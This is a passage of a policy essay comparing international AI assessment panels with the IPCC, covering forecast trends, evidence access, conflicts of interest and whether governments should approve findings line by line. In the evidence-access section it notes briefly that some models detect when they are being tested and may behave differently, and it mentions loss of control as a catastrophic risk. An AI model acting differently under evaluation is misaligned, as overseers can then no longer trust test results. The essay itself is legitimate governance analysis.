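*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model, and so draws attention away from the company's liability. It also criticises the panel for choosing this case and for working opaquely. The panel did say that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, which partly answers the criticism. But the criticism shows that a panel can influence the debate through its choice of subject as much as through its wording.

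### Speed and access to evidence

An IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task an AI agent can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, that length would grow more than 1,000-fold in six years. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a chart showing a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024, which would mean roughly 50,000-fold growth over the same period. Neither trend has to continue, but an assessment that took six years would describe systems no longer in use.

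Even the faster AI reports go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to the 2026 edition. In these forecasts, experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. By July, the UN panel was reporting a top score of 88% on FrontierMath.

The February report also includes four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They may hold up better because they cover a wider range:

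- **Progress stalls:** AI does quickly what takes people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows:** AI is a useful assistant that can handle standard tasks on a computer.
- **Progress continues:** AI works like an expert colleague and completes many professional tasks that take people a month.
- **Progress accelerates:** AI matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work.

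The OECD considers all four plausible and gives no probabilities, much as climate scientists do with emissions scenarios. But the scenarios describe what AI can do, not the harm it causes, so a reader can't work out the risk of catastrophe from them. One forecast in the report comes closer to a warning sign. AI experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would make six years of progress in two within the next few years. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI became better than human researchers at month-long projects.

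Climate scientists also have easier access to evidence. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, but outside researchers could study the atmosphere themselves and reached the same results. By contrast, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the UN panel notes that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. More access would not fully solve the problem, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

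### Interests and the missing theory

AI experts often have a financial stake in AI. Many work for AI companies or own shares in them. Some panel members have held senior industry jobs, such as Silvio Savarese of the UN panel, who has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. It is hard to say which way this biases their judgement. An employee may play down dangers that could lead to regulation, or exaggerate them because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Researchers funded by foundations worried about extinction also have an interest.

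Members of the UN panel promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Since 2011, the IPCC has required its authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps, but it doesn't reveal intellectual commitments, and the people who know most about a subject tend to have a stake in it. Bengio leads a non-profit organisation that is developing AI without goals of its own, and the February report lists this approach as a promising research direction. IPCC authors likewise assess their own published papers.

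The lack of an agreed theory may be the largest obstacle. Climate scientists who disagree about sensitivity still share the same physics, so they can usually identify which measurement would settle the matter. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on a meeting of more than 100 AI researchers and officials from 11 countries. The participants broadly agreed on what to study, but that included how to assess AI risk quantitatively at all, which the paper calls an important open area of research.

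### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The plan became a looser partnership of governments. In 2023 the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt called for a similar body focused on safety. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now comes closest to these proposals. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, and the panel also plans short briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment.

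The main argument for going further and copying the IPCC is legitimacy. Most governments lack the staff to assess advanced AI themselves, and they may distrust a report written by experts from the few countries that build it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that such panels need both scientific credibility and political support to keep their authority. If the American and Chinese governments had to approve a sentence about loss of control, neither could later dismiss it as foreign propaganda.

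The same requirement would let either government block the sentence. The American government has already voted against the panel's membership, and both countries have leading AI companies to protect. The Saudi interventions of 2021 suggest how a government might do it. A delegate could demand a probability for every statement about catastrophe, knowing that the authors had none, and then ask them to delete whatever they could not quantify. The UN does not currently review or approve the panel's findings, so the panel was able to publish a brief on the Hugging Face incident within months. Governments would probably have taken longer to agree on it, and might have removed its warning that stopping one incident does not prove that people can control AI.

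On balance, line-by-line approval looks like a poor choice for AI while the field changes this quickly and experts disagree this much. Other IPCC practices, such as publishing answers to reviewers and rating the strength of the evidence separately, would have fewer drawbacks for the AI panels.

The panels could also report disagreement more precisely than the IPCC does. Under the UN panel's rule, readers know that some members may reject some statements, but not which statements or how many members. The panel has only 40 members, so it could vote on each claim about catastrophe and publish the count with the minority's reasons. A government would learn more from "Twenty-six of 40 members think a permanent loss of control is possible by 2040" than from "experts disagree", and the other 14 members would not have to endorse the claim.
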